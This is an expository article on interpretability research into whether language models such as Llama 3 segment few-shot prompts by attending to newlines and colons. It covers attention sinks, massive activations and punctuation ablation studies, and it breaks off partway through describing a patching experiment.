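# Delimiter-based positional encodings: how language models use newlines and separators to segment prompts

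## Few-shot prompts, attention and the delimiter hypothesis

Delimiter-based positional encoding is a proposed mechanism by which large language models keep the parts of a prompt apart. A delimiter is a token that marks a boundary in text, such as a newline, colon, table bar or closing quotation mark. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, suggested that parts of a model gather information from all the delimiters before a word and store it with that word. The model's internal record of the word would then reflect how many delimiters come before it. They were describing few-shot prompts, which contain some worked examples followed by an unanswered one.

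Here is a short few-shot prompt for judging film reviews, in the format Cho and colleagues used. Each \n stands for the newline character that ends the line.

```
sentence: a warm and funny film sentiment: positive \n
sentence: the plot goes nowhere sentiment: negative \n
sentence: I would watch it again sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, each with an input text and its label. The last line is the test query, and the model has to supply its label. A human reader sees three separate lines, but the model receives one sequence of 30 tokens (counting each word, colon and newline as one), and nothing in the input marks which tokens belong together. Closeness is a poor guide, since the label "positive" is four tokens before "the plot" and seven tokens after "a warm", yet it belongs with "a warm".

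Cho and colleagues write such a prompt as [x₁][s₁][y₁] … [x_k][s_k][y_k][x_q][s_q], where x is an input text, y is its label, and s is the forerunner token, the token just before a label, at which the model predicts that label. The subscript q marks the test query. In the example, x₁ is "a warm and funny film", s₁ is the colon after the first "sentiment", and y₁ is "positive". The notation leaves out the newlines, which is slightly awkward for this topic, and it doesn't show that the colon before a label is both a delimiter and the position where the model makes its prediction.

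There is some evidence that models segment demonstrations correctly. Cho and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B's internal vectors at forerunner tokens with a separate encoder model's embeddings of the same input texts. They measured how far the two agreed on which texts are similar, and agreement rose as they put more demonstrations before the text. They concluded that the model segments the demonstrations correctly, because if it were blending neighbouring ones together, more preceding text should have reduced agreement. However, they inferred this from the quality of the encoding, which could improve even with some blending because extra demonstrations also make the task clearer.

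### How information moves between tokens

A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a newline. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network.

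The attention part of a layer consists of many heads working in parallel, 64 per layer in Llama 3 70B. A head copies a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to the current one. To do so it multiplies each token's residual stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (The query vector has nothing to do with the test query.) The product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score for how well the two match, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

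$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention weights for token i are positive and sum to 1, and a key whose scaled score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The output o_i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The head multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token i.

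Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head reads and copies in separable operations, with queries and keys determining which tokens it reads from and value vectors determining what it copies. A head can therefore give a newline a very large weight and still copy almost nothing from it, if the newline's value vector is small.

Both sums stop at position i because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The vectors in the first demonstration are therefore the same whatever follows it. A token's vector can reflect how many newlines come before it but not how many come after.

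A delimiter can affect a later token only through attention, because everything else in a layer works on one token at a time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* by comparing two prompts of equal length that differ at a single position, such as a newline in one and a comma in the other. Every other token starts with the same vector in both prompts, so at the first layer where one of those tokens' vectors differs, the attention output at that token must also differ.

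A newline can also change a head's attention output indirectly. The proof separates three cases. The head may attend to the newline itself, or to a token in between whose vector already carries information from the newline. Or the head may only redistribute its weights over tokens that have not changed, because a newline that takes a larger share of the softmax leaves less for the rest. A plot of attention weights in a single layer shows direct attention to the newline but shows little about information passed through other tokens.

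### Why token positions do not mark segments

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that attention without a mask takes no account of token order, so shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore add a positional encoding. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding. BERT, an encoder model from 2018, also added a segment embedding, which explicitly labels the part of the input each token belongs to. The few-shot prompt above has no such labels.

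The common form today is rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings*, list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it. RoPE splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, with R(φ) standing for rotation by the angle φ,

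$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance between the tokens. Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds. In a head with 128 dimensions and the usual settings, the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000, so a head can be sensitive to both short and long distances.

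RoPE may not remain dominant. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes a shift in hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention over the whole text with layers that need less compute. Their ordinary attention layers went from full RoPE to partial RoPE and, in recent models such as Kimi K3, to no positional encoding.

RoPE encodes distance in tokens, but segments, the stretches of a prompt between delimiters, vary in length. Suppose only the second review in the example changes, to "the plot goes nowhere for two hours and the ending makes no sense at all". The test query now starts at token 33 instead of token 22, but two newlines still precede it.

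| Part of the prompt | Tokens, short version | Tokens, long version | Newlines before it | Newlines and colons before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input text | 3–7 | 3–7 | 0 | 1 |
| First label | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Second input text | 14–17 | 14–28 | 1 | 4 |
| Second label | 20 | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| Input text of the test query | 24–28 | 35–39 | 2 | 7 |
| Final colon | 30 | 41 | 2 | 7 |

Relative distance fails in the same way as absolute position. The token twenty places before the final colon is the label "positive" in the short prompt, but in the long prompt it is the word "and" in the middle of the second review. The delimiter counts are the same in both prompts.

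*Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that attending to the nearest newline is harder for a head than it seems. Suppose that a newline's key scores Δ higher than an ordinary token's because of its content. To prefer the latest newline over older ones, the head must also lower scores with distance, by at least some amount δ per token. A newline i tokens back then has an advantage of at most Δ − iδ over an ordinary token at the current position, so the ordinary token scores higher once i exceeds Δ/δ. With Δ = 5 and δ = 0.25, the head fails when the latest newline is more than 20 tokens back, and many reviews are longer than that.

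Golovneva and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and it remains only an intuition for the models discussed here. It treats content and position as separate terms that are added together, whereas RoPE mixes them. It also covers only a single attention step. In a model with many layers, an early layer can instead mark each token with information about its segment, and a later layer can match tokens by that mark, however far apart they are.

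### The hypothesis as four claims

The delimiter hypothesis is a proposal about what the mark is and where it comes from. Cho and colleagues grant that positional encoding lets heads find nearby tokens, but they doubt that it suffices to separate parts of uncertain length. They propose that some heads merge the representations of all preceding delimiters into every token, so that tokens with the same number of preceding delimiters become similar and tokens with different numbers become distinct. They put this forward in an appendix, on the strength of attention maps from an example input. The proposal bundles together four claims:

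1. Some attention heads in early layers give much of their weight to delimiters, and they do so from tokens throughout the prompt.
2. This attention writes information into the residual stream of each token.
3. The information reflects the number of delimiters that precede the token.
4. Later layers use the information to keep segments apart.

Evidence that heads attend to delimiters is not enough to show that the model segments its prompt by counting them. A head may attend to newlines and copy almost nothing from them. It may also copy the fact that a newline occurred earlier without copying how many there were, because attention weights sum to 1 and two identical newlines can share the weight that one would have had. Even if the model holds an accurate count, later layers may not use it.

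The hypothesis is also vague about which delimiters the heads count. If they counted only newlines, the count would equal the segment index: 0 for the first demonstration, 1 for the second and 2 for the test query. But Cho and colleagues also include colons, which would give an input text and its label different counts (1 and 2 in the first demonstration, as the last column of the table shows). Later layers would then have to group counts 0 to 2 as the first demonstration, 3 to 5 as the second, and so on. This is possible when every demonstration follows the same template, but it is harder than matching equal counts.

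### A learned signal and a built-in one

The name "positional encoding" can cause confusion with RoPE, a formula that its designers built into the architecture and that acts on every token from the first step of training. A delimiter-based encoding, if it exists, is something a model learns during training.

The delimiter signal and RoPE would also act in different parts of the model. RoPE rotates queries and keys. It does not modify the residual stream they are computed from, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* It usually leaves value vectors unrotated too, according to Li. The delimiter signal would be part of the residual stream and available to every later layer.

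Some researchers have built segment positions into the architecture. Golovneva and colleagues compute a gate between 0 and 1 for each earlier token and use the running sum of the gates as the position. If the gate is 1 at full stops and 0 everywhere else, the sum counts sentences. *Two Stones Hit One Bird* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives each token one encoding for its position within its segment and another for the segment itself. These designs show what a segment index could do for a model, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary model learns one.

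Better support for that possibility comes from models that learn position without a positional encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models of this kind and found them competitive with standard ones. Using probes, simple predictors trained to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors, they recovered a notion of absolute position throughout the network. They conjecture that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each token. Ruscio and colleagues also found traces of absolute position in RoPE models, and attribute part of the effect to the softmax, whose denominator gains one term with each token. In their measurements, the effect is small beyond about the first 25 tokens. A delimiter count would be a similar quantity, but would include only a few kinds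 of preceding token.

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, report a less encouraging result. They trained small six-layer encoders and probed them for the segment index, with boundaries at newlines and sentence-ending punctuation. The probe never explained more than 30% of the variance in the RoPE model, against up to 95% in a model with learned absolute positions. The higher figure is partly due to the segment index rising with token position, which lets a probe do well by reading position alone. The lower figure means that RoPE did not give those models a usable segment index. But encoders have no causal mask, and so lack the asymmetry that Haviv and colleagues think makes counting possible, which leaves the question open for decoders such as Llama 3.

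## Early attention to colons and newlines in Llama 3

The evidence that early heads attend to delimiters comes from two attention maps in an appendix by Cho and colleagues. Both show layer 2 of Llama 3 70B. One covers all the heads at a single token, and the other covers all the tokens in a single head.

### The model and the prompts

Cho and colleagues worked mainly with two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and two of Falcon (7B and 40B). By default, they report results for Llama 3 70B because it is deep and narrow, with 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes the successive steps of a computation easier to see. To save memory, they ran the 70B model in 4-bit form, rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. The rounding shifts attention weights a little, but it probably can't create a strong attention pattern on its own.

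Their test inputs come from six sentence classification datasets. By default they sampled 512 test texts per dataset and put four demonstrations in front of each. These are the templates for one demonstration:

| Dataset | Template | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | `sentence: [text] sentiment: [label] \n` | negative, positive |
| MR | `review: [text] sentiment: [label] \n` | negative, positive |
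| Financial Phrasebank | `sentence: [text] sentiment: [label] \n` | negative, neutral, positive |
| SST-5 | `sentence: [text] sentiment: [label] \n` | poor, bad, neutral, good, great |
| TREC | `question: [text] target: [label] \n` | short, entity, description, person, location, number |
| AGNews | `news: [text] topic: [label] \n` | world, sports, business, science |

Each demonstration has three template delimiters: two colons and a newline. A prompt with four demonstrations and a test query therefore has 14, including the final colon. The input texts also contain commas and full stops, in varying numbers.

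### Two maps of layer 2

The first map shows how each head in layer 2 distributes its attention from the final colon of one prompt. Most of the heads focus on delimiters, whereas at layer 21 most heads at the same token attend to the text of the test query. The second map shows head 53 of layer 2 for one input. Every token in the prompt, including ordinary words, attends more to the delimiters than to other tokens.

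The second map is needed because the final colon is an unusual token, being both a delimiter and the point of prediction. A mechanism that marks each word with its segment has to work at every word. Head 53's attention pattern is consistent with such a mechanism, but it is only one head. In a 100-token prompt, layer 2 computes 6,400 sets of attention weights, one for each head at each token, and the two maps show about 160 of them. The other heads that favour delimiters at the final colon may do something quite different at other tokens.

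Cho and colleagues infer their delimiter-based positional encoding from these maps. They argue that so many heads would contribute to it because dividing text into local segments is a crucial step in language modelling, so pre-training favours learning it. They label this an assumption and call the whole appendix "a prototypical discussion".

That caution is appropriate, since attention weights alone do not show that tokens with equal delimiter counts end up with similar vectors. Cho and colleagues did not average the delimiter pattern over inputs, although they had 512 test texts per dataset. They also did not ablate the layer 2 heads to see whether segmentation fails without them. Their ablations on Llama 3 8B cut connections among input texts, forerunner tokens and labels, but did not target the newlines.

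They did not probe for the delimiter count either, although their centroid classifier was suitable for this. It averages the internal vectors of each class and assigns a new vector to the class with the nearest average. They trained it to recognise labels such as "positive", but they could have tested the inference fairly directly by training it on the number of preceding delimiters. The input texts would need to vary a lot in length, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by using token position, as the segment probe of Lequeu and colleagues could.

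### Measuring a head's delimiter share

"Most heads focus on delimiters" is a judgement by eye, but it is easy to turn into a number. Define a head's delimiter share at token i as the sum of its attention weights on delimiters, and compare it with the share the delimiters would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With D for the set of delimiter positions,

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in D,\; j \le i} a_{ij}, \qquad U_i = \frac{\text{number of delimiters up to } i}{i}$$

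In a demonstration of 20 tokens with 3 delimiters, the uniform share U at the last token is 3/20, or 15%. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the three delimiters gives them four times their uniform share. The uniform share hardly changes over a whole prompt. Four such demonstrations and an 18-token test query have 14 delimiters in 98 tokens, or about 14%.

For other kinds of head, Cho and colleagues use a threshold of five times uniform attention. By that rule, a head would have to give delimiters 75% of its attention to count as a delimiter head. The rule doesn't work for short texts. The demonstration "a warm and funny film" has only 11 tokens, so uniform attention would give delimiters 27%, and five times that is more than 100%.

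A ratio of odds avoids the problem:

$$\frac{S_i/(1-S_i)}{U_i/(1-U_i)}$$

Because the softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score, this ratio equals the average exponentiated score of the delimiters divided by the average for the other tokens. For the head above, it is 1.5 / 0.176 = 8.5. If the head favours delimiters equally strongly in the 11-token demonstration, their share of attention rises to 76%. The odds ratio stays at 8.5, but the simple ratio falls from 4 to 2.8, which would wrongly suggest a weaker preference.

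The next step is to average the share over many inputs. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) define a head's total attention to all positions that hold a given token type. Summing this over the delimiter types gives S. They also average separately for each type of attending token. The same split would show whether ordinary words attend to delimiters as strongly as the final colon does.

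Models usually receive a start token before the prompt, and it is often an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little information. If it receives 70% of a head's attention, delimiters can receive at most 30%, so it makes sense to exclude the start token and rescale the remaining weights. The template words "sentence" and "sentiment" are a good comparison group because they recur as regularly as the colons. If they receive just as much attention, the head is responding to the repeated template and not to delimiters in particular.

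### How the tokenizer changes the count

All of this depends on knowing which tokens are delimiters. A tokenizer first splits the text into pieces using a fixed pattern, and *TokEval* (2026) explains that no token can cross the boundary between pieces. Characters within a piece can merge into one token if that token is in the vocabulary.

PyTorch's documented pattern for a Llama 3-style tokenizer groups punctuation with any newlines directly after it, and spaces with a newline that follows them. The templates above put a space before each newline, so the delimiter can be a single token containing both. If a label instead ended in a full stop with the newline right after it, the full stop and newline could merge. Merging them would change a demonstration from 21 tokens with 4 delimiters (19%) to 20 tokens with 3 delimiters (15%). A blank line (two newlines in a row) can also become one token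 and add only one to the count.

A script that searches only for the plain newline token can badly mismeasure attention to delimiters, because it misses the newline token with a space in front. Suppose the 20-token demonstration contains one such newline and two colons, and a head gives 40% of its attention to the newline and 20% to the colons. The script would report a delimiter share of 20% against a uniform share of 10%, when the correct figures are 60% and 15%. Converting every token back to text and checking whether it contains a delimiter is safer.

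Comparisons between models have the same difficulty, because the same prompt can contain different numbers of delimiter tokens in different models. The GPT-4o pattern, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes it, also keeps line endings with the punctuation before them. But it lets a punctuation mark join the word after it, so in "sentiment:positive", written without a space, the colon could merge with the label and the forerunner token would disappear. *TokEval* approximates Claude's pattern using token counts from Anthropic's interface, and in that approximation newlines are separate from spaces.

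### Attention to separators in other models

Other researchers have found heavy attention to separators in several models, which broadly agrees with the maps. But each of the measurements below uses a different kind of text or counts delimiters together with other tokens, so none is a replication.

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the idea that early layers attend more to punctuation. It measured attention from the first answer token in LLaMA 2 7B, averaged over the TruthfulQA questions. In layers 0 to 4, punctuation received a larger share of attention than content words or function words. But the punctuation category includes the start token, which received strong attention at nearly all layers in the paper's worked example, so commas and question marks may account for little of punctuation's share.

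A much larger study has a similar problem. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B from 102,400 tokens of novels. One group of tokens took 84% of the attention at layer 2, compared with 60% on average and 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. Layer 2 stands out here too, but the group combines newlines with the start token, the first 64 positions of each text and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention, so the newlines' own share could be large or small.

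Oskin also found that at layer 2, the residual stream vector of the first newline is 712 times as long as the median token's, while those of the second, third and tenth newlines are of ordinary length. The length of a vector is not an attention weight, and few-shot prompts may behave differently from novels. Still, the finding fits poorly with the counting hypothesis, because if heads single out the first newline, they could separate the first demonstration from the rest but would have little information about how many newlines came later. More favourable evidence comes from vision-language models, where *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports that each delimiter between images receives substantial attention.

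In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied Llama and Qwen models and found that full stops and newlines in early layers attend disproportionately to themselves, whatever text comes before. In head 53, by contrast, all tokens attend to delimiters, though both patterns could exist in different heads of the same layer. The finding slightly weakens the evidence from the first map, where the attending token is a colon. If colons behave like full stops, some of that colon's attention to delimiters may be attention to itself, which a measurement should count separately.

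Attention to separators also appears beyond the early layers. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows attention maps for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a maths word problem, in which commas and full stops receive heavy attention in several layers. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the same for commas, full stops and line breaks in generated maths answers, across multiple layers and heads. These results are compatible with the hypothesis, which requires early heads to attend to delimiters but allows later heads to do so too. The encoder model BERT differs more sharply. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) averaged attention over 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that heads in deep layers often attend to full stops and commas, while early heads attend to the start token.

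Ordinary newlines may also be weaker signals than purpose-made delimiters. *Think in Sentences* (2026) fine-tuned a model on text with a special delimiter added between sentences. The last token of each sentence attended much more to that delimiter than to full stops or newlines, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of natural punctuation. *SepSeq* (2026) inserted separators into long sequences of numbers without any training, and these separators also drew more attention than the standard delimiters across layers and heads. Newlines are less ambiguous in a few-shot template, where the newline always ends a demonstration, so results from novels or maths answers may underestimate how much attention newlines receive in the prompts Cho and colleagues used.

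## Does attention to a delimiter carry information?

The main alternative to the delimiter hypothesis is that heads attend to delimiters when they have nothing to copy. If so, the newlines in head 53's attention map are attention sinks, and the large weights on them are weak evidence of what the head writes. Both explanations predict the same attention map, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

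### Why a head needs somewhere to rest

Suppose an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Most words in a short prompt have no earlier occurrence, so the best output is usually nothing. The softmax makes this difficult because its weights always add up to 1, so the head outputs a weighted average of value vectors even when nothing matches. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't help, because subtracting 10 from each one shrinks the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged.

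An attention head's output can still be close to zero if some token has a very short value vector. During training, the head can learn to give that token a fairly high score by default. A real match scores even higher and gets most of the attention weight. When there is no match, the default token gets that weight instead, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Here is an invented example of a head attending from the final colon of the film review prompt:

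| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two newlines together | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "again" | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| All other tokens together | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The newlines receive 70% of the attention but account for only about 10% of the last column's total (0.07 of 0.67), so an attention map of this head would be very misleading.

The newlines still affect the output, because they take weight from the other tokens. If they were missing and the other scores stayed the same, the remaining weights would each grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the head's output would be about three times as large. A sink can therefore reduce a head's output even when it adds nothing itself.

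An experiment on Mistral 7B supports this. Oskin took a head's attention to sinks and spread it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. At both layers tested, this did more damage than switching the head off, so copying irrelevant text was worse than copying nothing. Heads vary a lot in how often they rest, defined as putting at least 90% of their attention on sinks. The median head rests at 3.8% of tokens, but a quarter of heads rest at more than 22.6%.

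### From BERT's separator to norm-weighted attention

BERT's input contains a special separator token, [SEP], and *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that many attention heads attend heavily to it. The paper suggested that this attention might be a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) checked this by measuring the length of the vector each token contributes, and found that [SEP] contributes much less than its attention weights suggest.

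In the notation used earlier, with W_O for the matrix that a head applies to its output, this norm-weighted attention is

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert W_O\, v_j \rVert$$

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) similarly defines sinks as tokens that receive much attention but contribute little.

Some tokens may attract attention simply because they are common. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 receives attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data. If Llama 3 behaved the same way, newlines would attract a lot of attention whether or not they helped separate demonstrations.

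However, a vector's length is an imperfect measure of its importance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process audio and video as well as text, and found that the key vectors of sinks have almost zero length. Yet setting the most important dimension of those keys to zero greatly reduced attention to the sinks, and removing the dominant dimensions also lowered scores on two benchmarks. This result is about keys, but a short value vector could also matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Adding up lengths also overstates the total when vectors cancel each other.

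### Massive activations

Much of the recent work on sinks concerns massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in many models. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. They appear in only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline, so a text has at most four.

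The unusually large activations at the first token and the first delimiter are essential to the model but carry almost no information about the text. Setting them to zero cut Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages over other texts left accuracy at 69%. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that in the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", attention to the first word and the first full stop together added nearly the same vector to every token. They suggest that models use delimiters for this because delimiters have little meaning to overwrite.

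Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the numbers arise, starting with the first token. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies a fixed linear transformation to it, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. This pushes the token's vector towards a particular direction s. An early feed-forward network strongly amplifies vectors that point that way. For a normalised vector h, the output in each affected dimension is roughly

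$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where λ is very large. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output, which is why a few tokens end up with enormous values while most are unaffected. Almost any token will do in first place. In each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations there.

Full stops and newlines in the middle of a text can end up in the same state as a first token. Before each attention step, the model normalises every vector and multiplies it by learned scale factors. The embeddings of these delimiters happen to line up with the scale factors, so the resulting vectors are unusually large and the delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers. If a newline gives itself 95% of a head's attention, only 5% goes to the text before it. The newline is then almost as isolated as a first token, so it undergoes nearly the same fixed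 transformation and can trigger the same amplifier.

Normalisation removes most of the differences between tokens with massive activations. It divides each vector by its length, which depends mostly on a few huge values, so the other values shrink to almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B, the normalised vectors for these tokens point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. Their keys occupy only one or two dimensions, which makes the tokens an easy default target for an attention head but poorly suited to storing information about a particular demonstration.

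Sinks don't require massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7B model from scratch and counted the heads that had a sink. A head had a sink if a position in the first half of a 64-token text received over 30% of its attention on average. The standard model had sinks in 46% of its heads, and its largest activation was 3,818. Changing how the model normalises its vectors cut the largest activation to 92, but 42% of heads still had a sink.

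Adding a gate, a learned switch that can turn down a head's output depending on the current token's vector, removed most sinks. With one gate per head, only 6.4% of heads had a sink, and the model predicted text as well as before. With gates that ignored the input, the figure was 41%. This is strong evidence for the resting-place explanation, because heads mostly stopped using sinks once they had another way to reduce their output.

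### Can massive activations explain the layer 2 maps?

The attention maps in Cho and colleagues' appendix come from layer 2 of Llama 3 70B. The layer matters because in Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear at the output of layer 2, where the feed-forward network creates them after that layer's attention has run. The attention in layer 2 therefore can't be a response to them, and Sun, Chen and colleagues see attention concentrate on the affected tokens only from layer 3. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that sinks emerge in the layer immediately after the one that produces the massive activations.

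In Llama 3 70B they arise even later. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced massive activations to a small set of feed-forward weights and located those weights in several models:

| Model | Layer where massive activations arise | Delimiters affected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 32 | First full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 40 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 of 32 | None found at full stops |
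| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 80 | Broadly as in Llama 3 8B |

Oh and colleagues count layers from 1. Even if Cho and colleagues count from 0, their layer 2 is the third layer, which still comes before the massive activations, so sinks that depend on those activations can't explain the maps. Delimiters may not become this kind of sink in Llama 3 at all, although the example that Oh and colleagues report uses full stops, and newlines or colons could differ. These sinks would be a bigger concern for Falcon 40B, another model in Cho and colleagues' study, because Sun, Chen and colleagues list it among the models with massive activations at delimiters.

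Layer numbering may also explain the Mistral 7B result in the previous section, where layer 2 gave 84% of its attention to a group of tokens that included newlines. Oskin numbers layers from 0, so this is the third layer, and Oh and colleagues place the origin of Mistral's massive activations in the second. The 84% is therefore what one would expect in the first layer after the activations appear, and it provides little support for a special role of layer 2 in Llama 3 70B.

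Layer 2 could still contain sinks of another kind, because the delimiters tend to attend to themselves before the massive activations appear, and models can form sinks in several ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's first-token sink to three interacting parts, including the position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second's cut average attention to the first token from 56% to 2%. Erasing the first token's own embedding made almost no difference. Llama forms sinks without such position vectors, so it must form them differently.

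A fairly simple measurement is missing, which is to multiply the weights in the two maps by the lengths of the newlines' and colons' transformed value vectors. This would show whether those heads copy much from these tokens.

### Punctuation in three small models

There is good evidence that some delimiters carry information, at least in some models. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. After fine-tuning, all three models were at least 93% accurate.

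The main experiment intervened on the residual stream after one layer at a time. To test whether punctuation is necessary, they set the vectors of the full stops and the question mark to zero and kept everything else. To test whether it is sufficient, they did the reverse, keeping only the punctuation. The results differed sharply between models:

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
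|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Several, including 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | First only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about delimiters than it seems, because most of it comes from the question mark, which ends the prompt. If the model produces its answer there, as decoders normally do, the question mark's vector has to contain the answer by the last layers, as would the vector of any other final token. The full stops are more relevant to segmentation because they mark boundaries inside the prompt. They were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

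Setting a token's vector to zero also doesn't show whether the token carried information or served as a sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues ruined Llama 2 7B by zeroing four numbers that carried almost no information about the text. Zeroing a full stop could do harm in the same way, by removing a sink that other tokens rely on. This is less of a concern for GPT-2, where they found massive activations only at the first token, but the ablations above show that a token can be a sink without massive activations.

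A second experiment avoids this problem by swapping vectors between prompts, such as one that begins "Dave is nice." and another that begins "Ben is purple." Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of the first full stop in one prompt with the corresponding vector from the other. They then asked a question such as "Is Ben purple?" to check whether the model answered as if it had read the other prompt's sentence. If full stops were interchangeable sinks, the swap would have no effect.

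When the full stop was swapped for the one in another prompt, the share of DeepSeek's answers that followed the other prompt started just above 20%, jumped to around 60% at layer 4 and then fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence became much less effective at that layer. This suggests that by layer 4 the models have moved information from the sentence into its full stop, and that later layers read it from there. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had a negligible effect.

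It isn't clear why Gemma differs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with longer context windows may depend less on punctuation, but in their table DeepSeek has a longer window (16,000 tokens) than Gemma (8,000). They also mention that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model. The three models differ in many ways, so it is hard to conclude more than that storing sentence information in full stops is common but not universal.

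### Closing delimiters in Llama 3.1 70B

The most convincing evidence comes from a model closely related to the one in Cho and colleagues' maps. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B Instruct tracks the remaining length of a text. They began with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". By patching internal vectors between prompts with different target lengths, they found that information about the length reaches the token "-word" at around layer 4. Layer 18 is the last layer at which later tokens read it from there.

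To find the heads responsible, Dunefsky and colleagues used norm-weighted attention to measure how much each head in layer 18 copies from "-word" to each later token. Only heads 24, 28 and 30, which they call countdown heads, copied a noticeable amount. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 in the middle and head 30 at the end, and their combined output peaks just before the target length.

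The countdown heads show that a fixed value vector can deliver changing information. The value vector of "-word" stays the same while the model writes its sentence, so any change in what a head copies from it must come from the attention weight. A head could in principle use a delimiter in the same way, even if every newline had the same value vector, though short value vectors would weaken the signal.

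Dunefsky and colleagues then turned to prompts that don't state a length. Each prompt contains random strings of letters and digits between backticks, all of the same length. After two strings of 40 characters, the model expects a third to end at about 40 as well. The closing backtick of each string is an obvious place to store that length, and they tested it as follows:

1. They made a destination prompt with two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, and a source prompt with two strings of 10 to 24 characters.
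2. They added a third string to the destination prompt, as long as the first two.
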